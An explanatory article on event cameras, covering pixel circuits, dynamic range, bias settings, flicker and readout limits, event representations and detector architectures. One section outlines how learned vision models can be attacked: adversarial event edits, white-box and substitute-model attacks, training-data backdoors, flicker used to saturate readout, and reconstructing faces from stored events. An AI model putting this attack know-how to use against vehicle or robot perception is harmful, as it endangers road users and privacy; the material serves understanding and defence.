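# Event cameras as input for learned vision systems: how they work, where they help, and how their data can be attacked

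## How an event camera records light

An event camera is an image sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. An ordinary camera reads out all its pixels at fixed intervals, for example 30 times a second. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and produces output only when the light falling on it has become brighter or darker by a set proportion. This output, called an event, is a short digital message giving the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change. Event cameras are also called dynamic vision sensors (DVS), neuromorphic cameras and silicon retinas, the last two because the design imitates the eye. Developers have tried them in cars, robots, factory inspection and satellites, often as input for software trained on examples to detect objects or estimate motion. How well such software works, and how someone might deceive it, depends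 a good deal on what the pixels measure.

### From light to an event

*A Retina-Inspired Pathway to Real-Time Motion Prediction inside Image Sensors* (2025) describes the short chain of analogue circuits inside each pixel. A photodiode turns light into a small current. A photoreceptor circuit turns the current into a voltage that follows its logarithm, and a buffer shields this sensitive stage from the rest of the pixel. A difference amplifier then outputs the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at the pixel's last event. Two comparators test this difference, one for a rise and one for a fall. When it reaches either limit, the pixel emits an event and resets, making the present level the new reference.

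The logarithm arises because, at the tiny currents a photodiode delivers, the voltage across a transistor grows with the logarithm of the current through it. *Event Vision Sensor* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this relationship from the standard transistor equation. Doubling the light therefore adds the same voltage, about 20 millivolts, whether the scene was dark or bright.

Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, the most widely used survey of the field, write the rule for an ideal pixel without noise as follows:

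ΔL = ln I(t) − ln I(t − Δt) = p · C

Here I is the light intensity at the pixel, t is the current time, Δt is the time since that pixel's last event, and C is the positive contrast threshold. The polarity p is +1 for a rise in intensity (an ON event) and −1 for a fall (an OFF event). Each event consists of four values, (x, y, t, p), where x and y give the pixel's position on the chip.

If the threshold C is 0.2 and the brightness doubles, the natural logarithm of the brightness rises by about 0.69, which is enough to cross the threshold three times with 0.09 left over. The table shows one pixel in a dim scene and one in a scene a thousand times brighter.

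| Moment | Change in ln I since the start | Dim scene (units of light) | Bright scene (units of light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| First ON event | 0.2 | 12.2 | 12,214 |
| Second ON event | 0.4 | 14.9 | 14,918 |
| Third ON event | 0.6 | 18.2 | 18,221 |
| End | 0.69 | 20 | 20,000 |

Both pixels emit three ON events, although the light rose by 10 units at one and by 10,000 at the other. The leftover 0.09 counts towards the next event, which each pixel emits if the logarithm rises by another 0.11.

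A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a rise of 22 percent or a fall of 18 percent. Data sheets usually give the threshold as a percentage, but Qin and colleagues list two definitions in use, one logarithmic and one linear, so readers may need to check which one a manufacturer uses. Gallego and colleagues give the usual range as 10 to 50 percent. The ON and OFF thresholds can also differ, and then the same change up and down produces unequal numbers of events.

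The example assumes that the light changes slowly enough for the pixel to record each step. After each event, a pixel needs a short pause, called the refractory period, when it cannot respond to further changes. If the brightness finishes doubling during the pause after the first event, the pixel stores the new, higher level when it resets and never produces the second and third events. Qin and colleagues describe a newer circuit that subtracts one threshold step at each event instead of resetting to the present level, which preserves more of the signal.

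The spacing of the events also shows how fast the logarithm was changing. If the logarithm climbs steadily and the doubling takes 10 milliseconds, the three ON events come about 2.9 milliseconds apart. Dividing C by that interval gives the logarithm's rate of change. A faster doubling produces the same three events closer together.

What makes brightness change at a pixel? The light that reaches it is the product of the illumination and the share of light that the surface reflects. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so steady illumination drops out when the circuit takes the difference, and what remains is the change in reflectance. In most scenes that change comes from a moving edge. Gallego and colleagues approximate the effect as

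ΔL ≈ −∇L · v Δt

where ∇L is the brightness gradient (how steeply the logarithm of brightness changes from one point of the image to the next) and v is the speed and direction of the image motion. An edge that moves at right angles to its own line produces events at the highest rate, and an edge that slides along its own line produces none. When a van drives past, its front and rear edges give dense bands of events while its roofline gives few. The plain side panel gives almost none, because it has no gradient.

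Polarity depends on the motion as well as on the object. When a pedestrian in a dark coat walks past a pale wall, the leading edge of the coat produces OFF events and the trailing edge produces ON events. If the pedestrian turns around and walks back, the polarities on the left and right sides swap. A model trained only on people walking to the right may have learned a pattern that depends partly on their direction.

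The rule also accounts for the wide dynamic range of event cameras, which is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light a sensor can handle. Engineers state it in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. Gallego and colleagues give 60 dB (a thousand to one) for good frame cameras and more than 120 dB (a million to one) for event cameras. They attribute the wider range to the logarithmic photoreceptor, which compresses a huge range of currents into a small range of voltages, and to each pixel working independently, so that no single exposure time has to suit the whole image. At the mouth of a tunnel, pixels viewing the dark wall and pixels viewing the sunlit road can both respond to a 22 percent change.

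These figures depend on the light level at which the range begins. For the IMX636, a current sensor of about 0.92 megapixels, the manufacturer Prophesee gives more than 120 dB if the range begins at 0.08 lux, which is darker than full moonlight. If it begins at 5 lux, the lowest level at which the company guarantees every operating point, the figure is 86 dB, or about 20,000 to one. Pixels are also less sensitive and slower in dim light. Qin and colleagues note that the smallest change a pixel detects half the time grows as the light fades, and Prophesee's limit for the pixel's delay rises from 100 microseconds at 1,000 lux to 1,000 microseconds at 5 lux. So the three events in the example are the same in dim and bright light only within limits, and they come later in dim light.

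### What changes when there are no frames

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves about 30 milliseconds between images, and in that time a car at 60 km/h travels about half a metre. If someone steps out from behind a parked van just after one image is taken, the camera cannot record them until the next, when the car is half a metre closer. A higher frame rate shortens the wait but multiplies the data, and most of the added data repeats the previous frame. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, call this a trade-off between bandwidth and latency (the delay between a change and the response to it). To address it, they paired a frame camera with an event camera. The University of Zurich's *Two Cameras Plus AI* reports that the combined system can detect cars and pedestrians that enter the view between two frames.

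The gain in speed is large at the pixel. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels less than 2 millimetres during a delay of 100 microseconds, and less than 2 centimetres during the 1,000 microseconds allowed at 5 lux. A braking decision takes longer because a single event carries almost no information about what caused it. A model has to gather many events before it can recognise a pedestrian, and its computing time adds to the delay.

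Event cameras timestamp each event with microsecond resolution, but the timestamps can be less accurate than that because all pixels share one output channel, and events queue when too many arrive at once.

Event cameras produce slight motion blur, although they are commonly described as having "no blur". A frame camera with an exposure of 10 milliseconds smears a car passing at 60 km/h over 17 centimetres. An event pixel has no exposure time, but its photoreceptor needs time to respond to changes in light. In measurements that Gallego and colleagues cite for an early sensor, pixels followed variations up to about 3,000 cycles a second in bright light. They equate this with an exposure of 300 microseconds, which would smear the same car over 5 millimetres. In light a thousand times weaker, the limit fell to about 300 cycles a second, which increases the smear to about 5 centimetres.

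When nothing changes, the pixels send only some noise. The data rate therefore depends on the activity in the scene and not on the number of pixels, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). A frame camera with 1280 by 720 pixels delivers nearly 28 million pixel values a second at 30 frames a second, whether it faces a motorway or a closed garage door. An event camera delivers almost nothing when it faces the garage door, but it may deliver far more data than the frame camera when it faces the motorway or when the car carrying it turns sharply.

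This can be a safety problem. If a car waits at a crossing and a pedestrian stands still in front of it under steady light, the pedestrian produces no events until one of them moves. An event-based system must therefore retain information from earlier events or use a second sensor to detect whatever stands still.

A plain event camera also does not measure absolute brightness. Three ON events show that the light rose by a factor of about 1.8, but not whether the surface is now grey or white. Manufacturers have built hybrid sensors that record both changes and absolute brightness. In the asynchronous time-based image sensor (ATIS), an event triggers a second part of the same pixel to measure the light level, which makes the pixel at least twice as large. The dynamic and active pixel vision sensor (DAVIS) uses one photodiode for both events and ordinary grey frames, and according to Gallego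 and colleagues, the extra circuitry takes up only about 5 percent more area. Its frames have the same limits as other frames, including a dynamic range of only 55 dB.

Most event cameras also don't record colour. Sony's IMX636 and the smaller IMX637 are both black and white, according to Clarke's *Sony to sample event-based image sensors designed with Prophesee*. Laboratories have made colour versions by putting filters over the pixels, but they remain rare. An ordinary event camera can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one by little more than its position.

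### From the silicon retina to megapixel sensors

Misha Mahowald, then a graduate student, and Carver Mead developed the first silicon retina at the California Institute of Technology between 1986 and 1992. An image of a cat taken with it appeared on the cover of *Scientific American* in 1991. The chip was more an inspiration than a usable camera because its pixels were huge and responded unequally, and each board had to be adjusted by hand. In 2005, Patrick Lichtsteiner and Tobi Delbruck presented a sensor of 64 by 64 pixels that emitted events for changes in brightness. Delbruck (2023), in *Silicon retina history, live demo, and whiteboard pixel design*, credits it with the first reasonably uniform pixels of this kind and with a USB connection that let outsiders use it. Much of the early research relied on the version that Lichtsteiner, Christoph Posch and Delbruck published in 2008, which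 had 128 by 128 pixels, a dynamic range of 120 dB and a latency of 15 microseconds. Its pixels were 40 micrometres wide, and only 8 percent of their area collected light. Later designs addressed this by putting the photodiodes on one wafer and most of the circuitry on another beneath it. Prophesee and Sony showed such a stacked prototype in 2020, and Sony (2021) announced a product, the IMX636, with 1280 by 720 pixels. Each pixel is 4.86 micrometres wide and has about one sixty-eighth of the area of a 2008 pixel. In 2023, the chipmaker OmniVision combined a 15-megapixel colour image sensor and a 1-megapixel event sensor in one device (Image Sensors World, 2023).

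### Trained models and attacks on them

The software that processes the camera's recordings is now mostly a trained model, a mathematical function that turns an input such as a recording into an output such as "pedestrian". The function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples with known answers, measures how wrong each output is, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it a little. After many repetitions, training ends and the weights usually stay fixed. Developers then test the model on recordings they kept out of the training. The share it gets right when nobody has tampered with the recordings is its clean accuracy. Most models require a regular grid of numbers as input, so another step must first convert the events into one.

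A spiking neural network does not need that grid. Its basic unit, the spiking neuron, works rather like the event pixel. It adds up its input, and when the total reaches a threshold, it sends out a pulse and resets. In the common "leaky" version, the total also drains away over time, so whether the neuron fires depends on the timing of the incoming pulses as well as their number and strength. For example, a neuron might keep 90 percent of its total from one time step to the next, have a threshold of 1, and receive pulses worth 0.4 each. With a pulse at every step, the total runs 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, and the neuron fires at the third pulse. With an empty step between pulses, the third pulse brings the total only to 0.99, and the neuron does not fire.

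An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The alteration is typically small, and a person comparing the two versions might not notice it or would still give the right answer. Attackers often find one using the same calculation as training, but they change the input to increase the error instead of changing the weights to reduce it. In an ordinary image, the attacker changes the grey or colour values of pixels. With event data, the attacker can add events, delete them, move them in time or flip their polarity, so the size of an alteration must also be measured in other ways, such as the number of events altered or how far they moved in time. Some attacks aim for any wrong answer, while others aim for a particular one, which is harder.

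In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure, its weights and how it converts events into input, and can calculate directly which alteration does the most damage. Outsiders seldom know all this. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to measure the worst case, and a model's failure in such a test does not prove that an outsider could cause the same failure in a car on the road. Secrecy is still a weak defence, because an attacker can train a substitute model, find attacks that work on it and try them on the real one.

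Studies usually express the result as an attack success rate, whose value depends on how it is defined. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 recordings correctly. An attack on all 100 makes it misclassify 72 of those 90, and the 10 it already had wrong stay wrong. The attack success rate is 80 percent when calculated only over the recordings that the model originally had right. If it is instead defined as the share of all recordings that end up wrong, it rises to 82 percent because it includes the 10 that were wrong before the attack. The difference is larger for a less accurate model.

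A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some of the training examples and usually gives them a false label. The model learns the ordinary task, but it also learns to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Without the trigger it behaves normally, so its clean accuracy can be good and an ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor. An adversarial example, by contrast, exploits weaknesses that the model already has.

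An attacker can act in four places: the scene, the event stream, the training data and stored recordings of people. Acting in the scene requires no access to the electronics, only something in front of the lens, such as clothing or a light. These attacks are limited because each pixel responds only to changes in brightness. A printed pattern that deceives a frame camera produces events only along its edges, and only while it moves relative to the sensor. A light that changes in brightness produces events even without movement.

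An attacker who can alter the event stream between the sensor and the model has much more freedom. They can write events at any position and time, including sequences that no real pixel would emit, such as two events from one pixel closer together than its refractory period allows. A defender can look for these impossible sequences. The attacker also needs access to the stream through the cable, the driver software or the files. Experiments on recorded data generally assume this access, and whether it exists in a given vehicle is a separate question.

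An attacker who tampers with the training data does so earlier, perhaps years before the system is in use and far from the vehicle or robot. Anyone who downloads a public dataset or buys recordings from a supplier relies on everyone who previously handled the data.

An attacker who targets stored recordings of people wants to learn who was there or what they were doing, and need not make the model fail. Events may reveal this even though they contain no absolute brightness and mostly trace edges. Each event marks a known step in the logarithm of brightness, so adding up the steps at every pixel recovers much of how the brightness varied. Event-to-video reconstruction uses this information to train a network that turns events back into ordinary grey images, in which a face may be recognisable.

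## Setting thresholds, filters and data-rate limits

The examples so far used a contrast threshold of 0.2. On a real sensor, the user can change this threshold and several other settings that determine which changes in light become events. Manufacturers call these settings biases because they adjust the small currents and voltages that control each pixel's circuits. Prophesee's user guide *Biases* lists five that are generally useful: the ON threshold, the OFF threshold, a low-pass filter, a high-pass filter and the refractory period. According to the guide, a user can always reduce the noise, but only by losing some signals the pixel could otherwise detect.

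### What each setting trades away

A lower threshold lets the pixel respond to fainter edges, but it also produces more events at every strong edge and much more noise. Random fluctuations in the pixel's voltage roughly follow a bell curve, so the chance that one crosses the threshold drops steeply as the threshold rises. *Shining light on the DVS pixel* (Graça, McReynolds and Delbruck, 2023) confirmed this with measurements on a DAVIS346 sensor. A modest increase in the threshold can therefore remove most of the noise, but it also removes low-contrast objects. With a threshold of 0.2, a coat only 15 percent brighter than the wall behind it produces no events.

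The low-pass filter sets the photoreceptor bandwidth, which is the fastest change in light that the pixel can follow. Narrowing it suppresses flicker and rapid noise but delays the response and weakens fast signals. Pfrommer (2022), in *Frequency Cam*, pointed a camera with default settings at a surface lit by a light that switched abruptly on and off. The centre pixel produced 50 ON events per cycle at 10 cycles a second, 48 at 100 and about six at 1,000. The high-pass filter suppresses slow changes. Users often raise it to remove the background and keep only fast-moving objects, but this risks removing slow objects that matter, such as a distant pedestrian.

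A longer refractory period reduces the data because each edge produces fewer events, but it discards information about how strong the edge was. Graça and colleagues filmed a spinning disk with dots of different brightness in dim indoor light. The threshold and bandwidth together determined the faintest and fastest dots the sensor could detect. With a short refractory period, the brightest dots clearly produced more events than the fainter ones, but with a long one, bright and faint dots became hard to tell apart.

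### Noise, unequal pixels and dim light

Pixels emit some events even when nothing in the scene changes. In dim light, the main cause is shot noise, which arises because photons and electrons arrive at random. It produces scattered events of both polarities. *Exploiting Alternating DVS Shot Noise Event Pair Statistics to Reduce Background Activity* (2023) reports that, in near darkness, over 90 percent of pairs of successive noise events at a pixel had opposite polarities, and that these pairs were closer together in time than same-polarity pairs.

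In bright light, most of the noise comes from leakage. Each pixel stores its reference level as a voltage, which drifts slowly towards an ON event even under constant light. Each pixel therefore produces a regular series of ON events, which are more frequent in brighter light. Leakage also affects genuine events. Graça and colleagues explain that the longer a pixel has gone without an event, the smaller the rise in brightness it needs for an ON event and the larger the fall it needs for an OFF event. Noise is lowest at medium light levels.

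Thresholds also vary from pixel to pixel. When light rises evenly over the whole sensor, some pixels emit more events than their neighbours, and this uneven pattern is the same in every recording. A few faulty "hot" pixels fire almost constantly. *BiasBench* (Ziegler, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reports pixels with event counts orders of magnitude above the rest. If software scales each image by its highest count, one such pixel can push all the other values close to zero.

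Dim light also changes how edges are recorded, because the photoreceptor's bandwidth generally shrinks in proportion to the light, which slows its response. *v2e* (2020), which describes software for simulating events from ordinary video, shows this with grey and white stripes passing one pixel. Each edge produced about five events in moderate light, but only about two, with less regular timing, in a tenth of that light. Edges therefore look sparser and more smeared in night recordings than in daytime ones, and a model trained only on daytime recordings has had no examples of such edges.

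Higher resolution can make this worse. Smaller pixels pick up finer detail, so each must emit events at a higher rate, and a slow response then disturbs more events. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2022) found in *Are High-Resolution Event Cameras Really Needed?* that lower-resolution sensors could outperform higher-resolution ones in dim light and at high speed. The disadvantage disappeared for trained models when the training data included noisy night recordings, so it depends partly on what the model has learned.

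### When the readout is full

A pixel's bandwidth is separate from the readout bandwidth, which is the number of events per second that the whole sensor can send out. The sensor timestamps an event when it reaches the readout circuit, not when the pixel crosses its threshold. According to *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* (2026), Prophesee puts the delay between the two at about 60 to 70 nanoseconds for an isolated event on the IMX636. When many pixels fire together and their events queue, simultaneous changes receive different timestamps. If the overload continues, the sensor loses events.

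Pfrommer measured the effect on a sensor of 640 by 480 pixels with a limit of 50 million events a second. At saturation, the events were read out in a dense sweep from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right, whatever the scene contained. The 50 million limit allows each pixel slightly fewer than 163 events a second if all of them fire, too few to measure flicker faster than about 81 cycles a second. The practical limit was lower. Pfrommer could recover the frequency of a light flashing 64 times a second at the centre pixel when only that pixel was active, but the measurement deteriorated when a patch of 256 by 256 pixels was active and failed with the full sensor. The light on the centre pixel was the same each time, so the pixel lost events only because others were also using the readout.

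### A lamp that flickers 100 times a second

Many lamps on a 50-hertz mains supply brighten and dim 100 times a second. If such a lamp is 1.5 times as bright at its peak as at its dimmest, the natural logarithm of its brightness rises and falls by 0.405 in each cycle. With a threshold of C = 0.2, a pixel whose reference starts at the dimmest level emits two ON events as the lamp brightens and two OFF events as it dims, or 400 events a second. A dark road and a pale wall under this lamp produce the same number of events per pixel, so flicker can activate the whole sensor, not only the pixels along edges. If every pixel on a 1280 by 720 sensor responds this way, the sensor produces about 369 million events a second.

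FRAMOS's *Event Vision Sensor (EVS) Devkit FSM-IMX636 Fact Sheet* (2023) gives a maximum of 1.06 billion events a second for the IMX636, so the flicker alone would use about a third of that. Other sensors have less spare capacity. The table adds the DVXplorer, for which iniVation (2025) gives a limit of 165 million events a second; Pfrommer's camera; and the DAVIS346, with the limit that Gehrig and Scaramuzza list.

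| Sensor | Pixels | Events per second from the flicker | Readout limit per second | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMX636 | 1280 × 720 | 369 million | 1,060 million | 35% |
| DVXplorer | 640 × 480 | 123 million | 165 million | 74% |
| Pfrommer's camera | 640 × 480 | 123 million | 50 million | 246% |
| DAVIS346 | 346 × 260 | 36 million | 12 million | 300% |

These are high estimates for this lamp. A swing of 0.405 is barely larger than two steps of 0.2, so a pixel whose reference starts at some other level may emit only one event in each direction, which halves the load. The IMX636's nominal threshold of 25 percent also allows at most one event in each direction. Steady light from another source also reduces the flicker's contrast. If the lamp varies between 2 and 3 units and daylight adds a constant 10, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.08 and the flicker produces no events. Flicker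 is therefore mostly a problem at night and indoors.

Whoever controls the light can influence how much data the system must handle, and a stronger flicker can exceed the output limit of even the IMX636. If the lamp dims to 30 percent of its peak, a pixel can emit six events in each direction, and the total passes 1.1 billion a second. The connection to the computer may reach its limit at a lower rate. Vision Systems Design's *Prophesee Releases Event-Based Vision Evaluation Kit* (2022) gives a bandwidth of 1.6 gigabits a second for an evaluation camera with this sensor. At 369 million events a second, that leaves about four bits per event, while an uncompressed pixel position alone takes 20. The newest sensors have faster interfaces, and Qin and colleagues cite a maximum of 4.6 billion events a second.

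### What the filters on the chip remove

Some sensors can discard events before sending them out. Prophesee's *Event Signal Processing* describes three such functions on the IMX636. One of them, the anti-flicker filter, divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and cancels events that repeat between 50 and 500 times a second. That range includes flicker from mains lighting, but it may also include useful signals. Pfrommer used a periodic signal in this range to detect the spinning rotors of a drone in flight, and a filter tuned to the rotors' frequency could remove their events.

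A second filter thins out bursts, which are several events of the same polarity in quick succession at one pixel. One version keeps the first event and drops those that follow, so a doubling of brightness that produced three ON events looks the same as a 22 percent rise that produced one. Another version keeps the second event and can drop the rest. It removes isolated noise, but also any edge so faint that it produced only one event. Prophesee acknowledges that burst filtering removes texture.

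The last function, the event-rate controller, drops events across the image and over time to stay within a target rate. It protects the computer from overload but drops events regardless of their importance. If flicker produces 369 million events a second and the target is 100 million, an even reduction keeps only 27 percent of the events from every source, including a pedestrian crossing the road. The controller comes after the other two filters, so removing the flicker first leaves more of the target rate for events from motion.

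In *Optical Flow Estimation Using Event-Based Cameras*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Skullerud (2024) tested whether removing flicker helps a model estimate optical flow, the speed and direction in which each point of the image moves. The two recordings were made from a car in Zurich, one in the evening under flickering streetlights and one in daylight without flicker. Skullerud compared an existing filter called EFR, which treats each pixel separately, with a new one that works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Both filters run in software, so the results apply only indirectly to the filter on the chip.

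The filtered events went into two trained networks. TamingCM learns to find the motion that aligns the events into the sharpest image, a method that assumes steady light. E-RAFT learns from examples with known motion. The errors in the table are average distances, in pixels, between the estimated and true motion.

| Recording | Measure | No filter | EFR | Skullerud's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
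| Evening, flicker | Events removed | – | 63.2% | 50.4% |
| | TamingCM error | 3.36 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| | E-RAFT error | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Daylight, no flicker | Events removed | – | 36.4% | 19.5% |
| | TamingCM error | 3.25 | 3.17 | 3.20 |
| | E-RAFT error | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Skullerud's conclusion that filtering hardly affects accuracy holds for TamingCM but less well for E-RAFT, whose error in the evening recording rose by 43 percent with EFR and 23 percent with the new filter, though it stayed below one pixel. Nobody retrained the networks on filtered events, so part of the increase may come from input unlike their training data. The filters also thinned out edges and almost erased fine tree branches. In daylight, with no flicker to remove, they still deleted a fifth to a third of the events.

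The averages don't reflect one benefit of filtering, because the true motion was mostly unavailable for the road surface, where the flicker was strongest. On the road under a streetlight, TamingCM estimated motion roughly at right angles to the real direction, and filtering removed this false motion. Skullerud also cites public benchmark results for another recording with heavy flicker, on which TamingCM's error was 50 percent above its average and E-RAFT's was about 20 percent below its own. The recordings differ in more than their lighting, but the results fit the idea that a network can learn to tolerate flicker if its training examples contain it.

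### Finding settings that work

Prophesee recommends adjusting the low-pass filter first to reduce flicker, then the high-pass filter to reduce background noise, and the thresholds last. Values do not carry over between sensor models. Raising the low-pass value widens the bandwidth on the IMX636 but narrows it on the company's third-generation sensors, so copying settings from an old camera to its replacement may have the opposite of the intended effect.

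Automatic tuning would spare users this work. Early methods aimed for a suitable event rate, and *Feedback Control of Event Cameras* (Delbruck, 2021) used limits of 100,000 and 300,000 events a second. *On the Theory of Bias Tuning in Event Cameras* (2025) proves that, for a given scene and filter settings, exactly one pair of thresholds produces a chosen event rate with equal numbers of ON and OFF events. However, event rate is a poor guide to data quality because it includes events from noise and flicker as well as from objects of interest, such as pedestrians.

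Sefidgar Dilmaghani, Shariff and colleagues (2025), in *Autobiasing Event Cameras for Flickering Mitigation*, trained a small network to recognise flicker and let it control the low-pass filter. The system narrows the bandwidth by one step each second while the network detects flicker, and widens it again only after ten seconds without flicker. In tests with five people sitting half a metre from an IMX636, face detection improved at every flicker frequency from 25 to 500 hertz, in bright and dim light. Because the people were seated, the tests hardly measure how much a narrower bandwidth degrades performance in fast motion. The method is also slow for a vehicle, because going from the default to the narrowest setting takes seven seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels almost 120 metres.

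Comparing such methods is difficult because nobody can film exactly the same movement twice with different settings. For BiasBench, Ziegler and colleagues built repeatable scenes and recorded them over a grid covering the settings' ranges. A tuning program can then simulate changing a setting by switching to another recording. The scenes were a spinning dot, a board of blinking lights, and a static scene filmed by a camera on a robot arm. Tracking a black dot worked with 44 percent of the settings, and measuring the lights' frequencies worked with 55 percent. Visual odometry, which estimates the camera's own path from its recordings, worked with only 10.05 percent of the settings on one path and 18.81 percent on another. The grid includes extreme values that no careful user would choose, so these figures do not give the failure rate of a sensibly adjusted camera.

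At the lowest ON thresholds, the readout could not transmit all the events, and the recordings contained errors. At high OFF thresholds, a grey dot disappeared, although a black dot stayed visible at every threshold. A user who adjusts the camera with a high-contrast test object could therefore choose a setting that hides fainter objects.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to imitate a person's choice of thresholds. From three different starting settings, the model's choices allowed the dot to be tracked in 10, 8 and 10 out of 10 attempts. Tracking a dot is much easier than odometry, where even a person's judgement can fail. In one comparison, two recordings with the same thresholds but different filter settings looked alike when displayed as images, yet the odometry program recovered the camera's path from only one of them.

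## Turning events into input for a model

Most models need a regular grid of numbers, but an event camera produces an irregular list of events. Developers therefore have to choose an event representation, which is the form the events are converted into before they enter the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dense representations, which fill a grid, from sparse ones, which keep the events as separate items. The choice limits what a model can learn, because training cannot recover information that the conversion has discarded.

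### The same six events in five forms

Suppose a pale object moves from left to right past a row of four pixels. Within 10 milliseconds, the row produces six events.

| Event | Time (ms) | Pixel | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ON |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | ON |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | ON |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | ON |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | ON |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | OFF |

The object's front edge brightens pixels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and its rear edge then dims pixel 1. Pixel 4 produces no events. The next table shows how three kinds of grid represent the six events.

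| Grid | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count image, ON | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Count image, OFF | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voxel grid, bin 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Voxel grid, bin 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Voxel grid, bin 2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Time surface at 10 ms | 1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0 |

A count image records how many events each pixel produced, usually with separate counts for ON and OFF. It takes one addition per event and very little memory, but it discards the order of the events. Reversing the order of the six timestamps would leave the counts unchanged, so the image doesn't directly show which way the object moved. Some versions subtract the OFF events from the ON events, including the event frame defined in *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams* (de Miranda Neto, 2026). Pixel 1, with three events, then gets the same value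 as pixel 3, with one.

The result also depends on when the software ends one image and starts the next. If each image covers a fixed duration, a slow scene gives an almost empty image and a fast one gives smeared edges. If each image instead contains a fixed number of events, the images are about equally full but cover different lengths of time. In this example, an image of six events covers 10 milliseconds, and it would cover 20 if the object moved at half the speed.

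A voxel grid keeps some of the order by dividing the window into B time bins. Ren and colleagues give the usual formula, which first converts each event's time tᵢ into a position τᵢ on the scale of bins:

τᵢ = (B − 1) · (tᵢ − t_start) / (t_end − t_start)

Each event then adds its polarity to the two nearest bins, in proportion to how close they are:

V(b, x, y) = Σ pᵢ · max(0, 1 − |b − τᵢ|), summed over the events at pixel (x, y)

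With three bins, event 2 has the position 2 × 2/10 = 0.4, so it adds 0.6 to bin 0 and 0.4 to bin 1. The grid shows activity moving from pixel 1 to pixel 3, but it does not keep the events' exact times, and an ON and an OFF event close together in time at one pixel largely cancel out. De Miranda Neto writes the formula with B in place of B − 1. With bins numbered 0 to 2, this puts event 6 at position 3, beyond the last bin, and the event is lost unless the program corrects for it. Two programs that are both described as producing a voxel grid can therefore give a model different input from the same events.

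Memory grows with the number of bins. The usual input for driving detectors covers 50 milliseconds with ten bins and separate counts for each polarity. *The Role of Recurrent Memory in Event-Based Vision* (Xiang, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) also uses this input. It has 20 numbers per pixel, or about 1.5 million per window for a sensor of only 304 by 240 pixels, whether or not anything moved. Each bin spans 5 milliseconds and erases all timing within it, a loss that some attacks exploit. The model also receives events from the start of the window 50 milliseconds late, and in that time a car at 60 km/h travels 83 centimetres. The delay is longer than the gap between images from an ordinary camera running at 30 frames per second, although a system can shorten it by using overlapping windows.

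A time surface records how recently each pixel produced an event:

S(x, y, t) = exp(−(t − t_last) / d)

Here t_last is the time of the pixel's latest event and d sets how fast old activity fades. The table uses d = 5 milliseconds. The rise from 0.45 at pixel 2 to 0.67 at pixel 3 shows the direction of motion. The method requires storing one time per pixel and computing an exponential whenever a model needs the surface. Each new event overwrites the previous one. Pixel 1's two ON events no longer affect the surface, and a single noise event would also have erased them.

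A point cloud is the list of events treated as points in a space with two dimensions for position and one for time. The six events become six points of four numbers each, with no information lost. The model must then compute which points are neighbours, and the work grows with the number of events, so practical systems often keep only a sample. Designers must also choose how many milliseconds count as the same distance as one pixel, and this choice changes which points are neighbours.

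A spiking neural network can take each event directly as a pulse. If the leaky neuron from the first section, with its threshold of 1 and pulses worth 0.4, receives the five ON events 2 milliseconds apart, its total passes the threshold at the third event, 4 milliseconds after the first. On a chip that handles each event as it arrives, the conversion loses no information, and the neuron performs an addition only when a pulse arrives.

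Ordinary graphics processors work in fixed time steps instead. If each step lasts 5 milliseconds and allows at most one pulse per pixel and polarity, the two ON events at pixel 1 merge into one. The total after the first step is only 0.8, so the neuron does not fire until the second step, which ends at 10 milliseconds. Most spiking detectors work this way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuromorphic Object Detection* that these detectors still read image-like input in synchronised steps, mainly because their training methods depend on graphics processors.

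### How the main families of models work

The recurrent vision transformer (RVT), which Mathias Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza published in 2023, takes a grid of binned counts as input. *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection* (2026) describes its four processing blocks, which run in sequence. Each begins with a convolution, a small filter that slides over the grid, combines neighbouring values and shrinks the grid. Attention then combines information from different positions, using weights that depend on their contents. It works first within small regions and then between widely spaced positions across the whole image, which takes much less computation than comparing every position with every other. Finally, a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer with a stored state, combines the result with its state from earlier windows. The stored states of the last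 three blocks go to the part of the network that outputs boxes and labels.

The memory is there because a stopped car produces almost no events. Xiang and colleagues measured how much it helps by adding a memory to a detector that reads one 50-millisecond window at a time, while keeping the detector's weights fixed. They scored it by average precision (AP), which rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), averages AP over object classes and ten overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 percent. The memory raised mAP from 47.9 to 55.2. For the quarter of objects with the fewest events for their size, AP rose from 21.5 to 52.2.

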